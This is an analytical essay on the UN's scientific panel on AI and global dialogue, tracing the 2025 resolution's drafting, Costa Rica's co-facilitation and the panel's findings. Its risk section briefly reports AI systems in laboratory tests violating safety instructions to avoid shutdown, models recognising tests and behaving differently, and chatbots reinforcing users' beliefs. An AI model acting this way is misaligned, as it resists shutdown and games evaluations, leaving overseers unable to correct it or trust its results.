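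Oweke worries more about the balance between science and politics. In the UN's climate panel, governments help to choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. The developing countries wanted a looser link for AI, with some government guidance on administration and a greater role in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments got a vote on the list of members but not on what they write. This limits the principle that every state should have a seat, but the limit is necessary because a finding that 193 governments can edit is not much use as evidence.

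The resolution gave the Panel no rules of procedure, which Oweke blames on political expediency, so the members made their own. They formed seven working groups and met in Madrid in April. Each member could review the whole text and record a dissent but could not veto it, and no one recorded a dissent. The United Kingdom asked the Panel in February to publish its procedures, and in June it was still asking whether the methodology would be public.

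Oweke also says governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. Yet Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that his technology envoy would coordinate it, with staff from ITU and UNESCO (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

### Yearly reports on a fast technology

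A yearly report is quick by the standards of UN science. According to Oweke, a climate assessment takes six to seven years and a biodiversity assessment takes three. The Panel produced its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment, and a full report is due in 2027.

Some of the experts' figures will still go out of date quickly. They reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. But one company dominates the market for the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that is unlikely to change from one report to the next. Lasting facts like this matter more than the latest test score to a ministry deciding whether to train its own specialists or rely on a foreign supplier.

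Thematic briefs can fill some of the gap, and the members have discussed subjects such as child safety and the environment. Oweke points out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Publishing more often won't solve the whole problem, because researchers need months or years to measure an effect and companies don't wait for them. The United Nations (2026) summarised the Panel's warning that conclusive evidence may arrive only after governments have lost the chance to use it. Bengio's answer was to take more care where a mistake would do serious harm. Governments can still follow Chan Valverde's principle that evidence should inform decisions, but they should not wait for conclusive evidence before acting.

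### What the Panel found on the AI divide

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15%, and other countries share the remaining 10%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that access alone is a poor measure of the AI divide. The panel also considers whether a country has infrastructure, can train and keep skilled people, and can understand and regulate the AI it uses. A country that depends on foreign models and data centres may gain access but lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

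Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. At the Geneva Dialogue, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

Language makes the gap worse, because people speak more than 7,000 languages and developers build and test AI for a small fraction of them. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards designed elsewhere may also miss local crimes, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. These problems are perhaps the best support for Chan Valverde's 2024 request to include underrepresented regions, because leaving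 them out makes the safety evidence less complete.

The benefits depend on local conditions too. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. In places without such a network, the same software might diagnose patients who then go untreated.

### What the Panel found on risk

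The experts describe current harms, including sexual abuse images made with AI, cyberattacks that use AI, and chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs. They link these chatbots to severe mental health incidents and some deaths. They also warn that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may lead to catastrophe. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions.

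Much of this was familiar. Ressa said the Panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report, an earlier assessment that Bengio chaired. The Panel added agreement among experts from a much wider range of countries than is usual in writing on AI safety, including China, Russia, Iran and the United States.

The Panel's findings on testing are the most relevant to using science as a basis for policy. Models can memorise published answers, and some can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which outside bodies assess, but it has no power to demand the missing data.

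## How a small state can lead

Costa Rica has no large AI industry and no expert on the Panel, yet its ambassador helped write the Panel's rules. She had long argued that small states could have such influence. In an interview from about 2021, when she was deputy ambassador, she said that at the UN "the size of your country does not matter" and that "even the smallest mission can lead if the message is clear". The interview, the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Eighty years of uninterrupted male leadership at the UN*, is mostly about gender equality and disarmament and does not mention AI. Catalina Devandas Aguilar, another Costa Rican ambassador, gave a more practical reason for the same approach. She told Verga (2022), in *Costa Rica, transformative change, and the power of multilateralism*, that working through international bodies is "the only way" for a small country.

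### Holding the pen

The examples Chan Valverde gave in her interview are about campaigning. She said Costa Rica and 63 other states saved language on gender that would otherwise have disappeared from the outcome document of a meeting on small arms. She also described failing to deliver a "nuclear feminist manifesto" she had prepared for a high-level event on nuclear weapons, because she never got to speak.

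A co-facilitator leads differently, because she writes the draft but has to keep her own country's message out of it. On 4 June 2025 Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told governments that they had based the second revision on delegations' edits and on "bridging proposals" for the points in dispute. When two groups want incompatible things, whoever writes the bridging sentence decides roughly where the middle lies, and everyone then argues about that sentence. This takes experience and a sense of what each delegation can accept, so a country without data centres can do it.

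Costa Rica was also fairly easy to trust. It is one of the few countries that belong to both the OECD and the G77, and it has no large AI companies to protect. The same position makes it an unusual representative of the developing world. In July 2026, Salazar Canelos, the UN's senior official in the country, noted in *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs* that it had recently reached high-income status.

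Governments that agree on little else thanked the pair when the resolution passed. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia praised their willingness to consider states' approaches, and the United States thanked them for "ably steering this text to consensus". Delegates routinely thank chairs, so this is modest evidence of trust. However, even Iran, which complained at length about the result, did not accuse them of bias.

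Costa Rica led the AI talks jointly with Spain, which has nearly ten times as many people and is a member of the European Union, so the talks can't show what Costa Rica would have achieved alone. El Salvador and Estonia led the next stage, which suggests that other small states can also do this work if the Assembly's president appoints them.

### Eight months of drafting

The co-facilitators opened the talks on 17 January 2025. They heard stakeholders on 18 February and governments again the next day. On 28 February they published the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities for the establishment* (2025), which summarised those meetings without necessarily proposing wording, so governments could respond to the ideas before negotiating the text. The first full draft followed on 19 March. Delegations went through it five times before the first revision on 15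 May, and three more times before the second on 4 June. The third and fourth revisions followed on 24 June and 17 July.

The first revision proposed a much more elaborate structure than the final text. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a new General Assembly body called the Plenary on AI would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work. A committee of 20 would have appointed the experts. Twenty days later, the draft included neither body. A small state that leads the drafting can put an idea before 193 governments, but it can't keep the idea in the text if enough of them object.

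The second revision of the UN General Assembly draft was short, especially on capacity building, which its list of subjects for the Dialogue covered only with the words "capacity gaps". Global Partners Digital, a campaign group, reported in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the G77 could not support this draft and wanted arrangements that would help developing countries with their own AI policies and laws. The third revision added computing, skills and access to AI applications, along with a paragraph on what UN agencies should do. Most of that wording survived. The G77 secured it by withholding agreement, and the co-facilitators rewrote the draft quickly enough to keep the talks going.

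The main disputes developed as follows:

| | 15 May | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Adopted 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Panel | Committee of 20: governments elect half, the Secretary-General appoints half | Secretary-General proposes a list, considering nominations from governments and others | Same, with at most two members per nationality | Limit applies to affiliation instead; no mention of government nominations | Government nominations return; limit covers nationality and affiliation |
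| Governments' contact with the Panel | Plenary on AI, twice a year | One Assembly session a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Result of the Dialogue | Assembly declaration | Chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact | Separate Assembly resolution | Negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Other disputes ended earlier. In June, governments specified that the resolution did not cover military AI. They also changed the text so that it "requires" candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, instead of only encouraging them to.

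### The July deadline

Under the silence procedure, a text passes unless someone objects by the deadline. This suits a chair who has little power of her own, because a government that wants to stop the text has to object by itself instead of raising one more point in a crowded room. A delegation still waiting for instructions from its capital counts as agreeing.

The co-facilitators said on 4 June that they meant to use the procedure shortly after a meeting on 11 June. They did so more than a month later, when they sent out the fourth revision with a deadline of 18 July (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

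That draft did not become the resolution. A blog post, *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), reproduces a UN list of documents that includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, with no covering letter. The most likely explanation is that at least one government broke the silence. Neither this list nor the UN's own timeline, which stops at 17 July, identifies a government that did so.

Governments reopened the July draft before the UN General Assembly adopted the final text. The draft, the fourth revision, provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on priorities for AI governance. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue instead hold consultations to agree on common understandings. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* calls this the most significant change and says the earlier plan for a separate resolution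 on AI governance had been contentious.

The other change restored two rules for selecting the experts. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and no more than two members could have the same nationality. Britain said at the adoption that the nationality limit created no national entitlements and gave no delegation a role in designating members.

The two changes look like a trade, though nothing in the drafts proves that governments linked them. The G77 had asked for a role in nominations and a clear outcome for the Dialogue. It got some of what it wanted on nominations and less on the outcome. The United States objected even to the weaker provision on common understandings, so it was very unlikely to accept a negotiated declaration.

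### What makes a UN decision work

In a speech on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the adoption, Chan Valverde advised a working group on UN reform about how governments could create better mandates, the tasks that resolutions give to the organisation. She argued that a good mandate answers a clear need and has a narrow scope. Her example was the 2024 small arms conference, where governments created a technical expert group because 3D printing and new materials were changing how people make weapons. She also wanted officials to work out costs early. In 2024 the Assembly had called a high-level meeting on sea-level rise "within existing resources", but it later became clear that these would not be enough.

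She used figures from her year as chair of the First Committee to argue for fewer and better texts. The committee adopted 77 resolutions and decisions in 2024, up from 61 the year before, but only 27 of them without a vote. She suggested taking up some subjects every two or three years, to leave time for real agreement. She contrasted this with the UN's humanitarian work in 2025, when Costa Rica replaced the usual negotiated document with a short call to action that 151 states supported.

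The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a brief appeal in support of people in emergencies commits the governments that sign it to little, while negotiators of the AI resolution had to settle who would appoint whom. Still, the comparison supports her point that long negotiations over repetitive texts can waste time diplomats need elsewhere.

Finally, she said that "leadership makes a real difference", and that it matters whom the Assembly's president picks to run a negotiation and what experience they bring. She had an interest in saying so, as an ambassador who had often held such posts. Her First Committee figures show the limits of a good chair, since 50 of the 77 texts went to a vote while she presided. However, the governments that sponsor resolutions write them, so the chair doesn't control what they say.

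She did not apply these tests to the AI resolution, but it does well on most of them. The need was clear, the scope was narrow, and the Compact review may decide whether the two bodies continue. The resolution fails on costing, because governments told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", almost the phrase she criticised in the sea-level case, and heard an incomplete estimate just before they adopted the text. She had led that negotiation. A month later, in *Remarks on Mandate Implementation*, Chan (2025) said that implementation "is where credibility is tested" and called for assessments of what different kinds of reports and meetings cost.

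### Two meetings for stakeholders

In the joint remarks at the adoption, Chan Valverde described the consultations as inclusive and broad-based. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, objected that stakeholders were "only invited twice" over eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The timeline in the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* confirms the number, listing two meetings for stakeholders, on 18 February and 2 April, and 12 for governments.

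The first of these gave stakeholders a real but short chance to speak. According to the invitation, United Nations (2025), it would be held online to make it easier to take part. It was scheduled for three hours, with three minutes per speaker, so at most 60 people could have spoken. Stakeholders could also send written comments during February, and some commented later. For example, ICC (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, proposed line-by-line edits to the first draft.

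There is a reasonable case for talks among governments, which decide whether to attend the Dialogue and fund it. Delegates also find it easier to give up a position without an audience. More open talks may also favour those who can afford to follow them, which is easier for an international business federation than for a digital rights group in Nepal. Chan Valverde's own argument for the UN is mainly that every state has a seat.

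But this case is much weaker for the later months, when governments were deciding how much stakeholders could take part in the new bodies. Global Partners Digital complained that the June draft reduced stakeholders' role in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment and gave states more control over choosing the Panel. The phrase "other nominations", which had recognised candidates proposed by non-governmental groups, disappeared in July and did not return. Another three-hour online session in June would have taken little effort, and governments would at least have heard the objections before they settled the text.

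Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, also thought civil society's role had been limited, although they were otherwise positive about the resolution. They argued that states should lead but need other participants for legitimacy. Manger works for Germany's foreign ministry, so the criticism did not come only from those who were left out. In *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital has since rated the Dialogue itself "partly open", with medium barriers for civil society.

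### The price of consensus

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) described the two bodies as "mostly powerless", citing uncertain funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. The drafting history partly supports the charge that governments accepted weak commitments to reach consensus. Between June and August, negotiators replaced a future resolution on AI governance with consultations. Iran listed other G77 demands that had largely failed, including the plenary and dedicated fellowships for developing countries. The European Union was "not entirely satisfied" either, and said the process had been tougher than expected.

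The criticism applies more to what governments promised about AI policy than to the design of the two bodies. Mishra and Manger found the text unusually detailed, with explicit mandates, timelines and outputs. Some provisions, such as the rule on conflicts of interest, grew stronger during the talks. Critics also wanted different things. Global Partners Digital had asked governments to avoid Dialogue outcomes negotiated only by states, so the loss of the declaration was closer to what it wanted than to what the G77 wanted.

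The G77 has more than 130 members and could have passed a stronger text by vote without the support of any rich country. But many of the likely donors would have opposed the resulting Panel, and the UN relies on voluntary contributions to make the two bodies work. Argentina and, in part, the United States still distanced themselves from the weaker consensus text on the day it was adopted. But when the United States forced a vote on the Panel's members in February 2026, its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, The Republic reported. Chatham House concluded that imperfect cooperation was better than none, which seems right here, since the weak text kept nearly all the main AI powers involved.

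### Costa Rica's regional meetings

Costa Rica has also tried to lead within its region. On 4 and 5 December 2025 it hosted officials from more than 20 countries in San José for a regional policy dialogue on AI, organised with the Inter-American Development Bank. They worked in subregional groups on a roadmap for using AI responsibly in government, including in health, justice and public safety. The science ministry led for Costa Rica, and its minister, Bogantes Zamora, spoke of "a common roadmap" with neighbouring countries. Chan Valverde does not appear in the bank's account of the event.

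Costa Rica convened a second regional dialogue on 26 May 2026. Salazar Canelos, a UN official whose office works with the government on AI, credits it with helping to articulate a Latin American perspective on AI before the Geneva meeting. By May 2026, the science ministry had its own programme of AI diplomacy, which did not depend on who held Costa Rica's UN post in New York.
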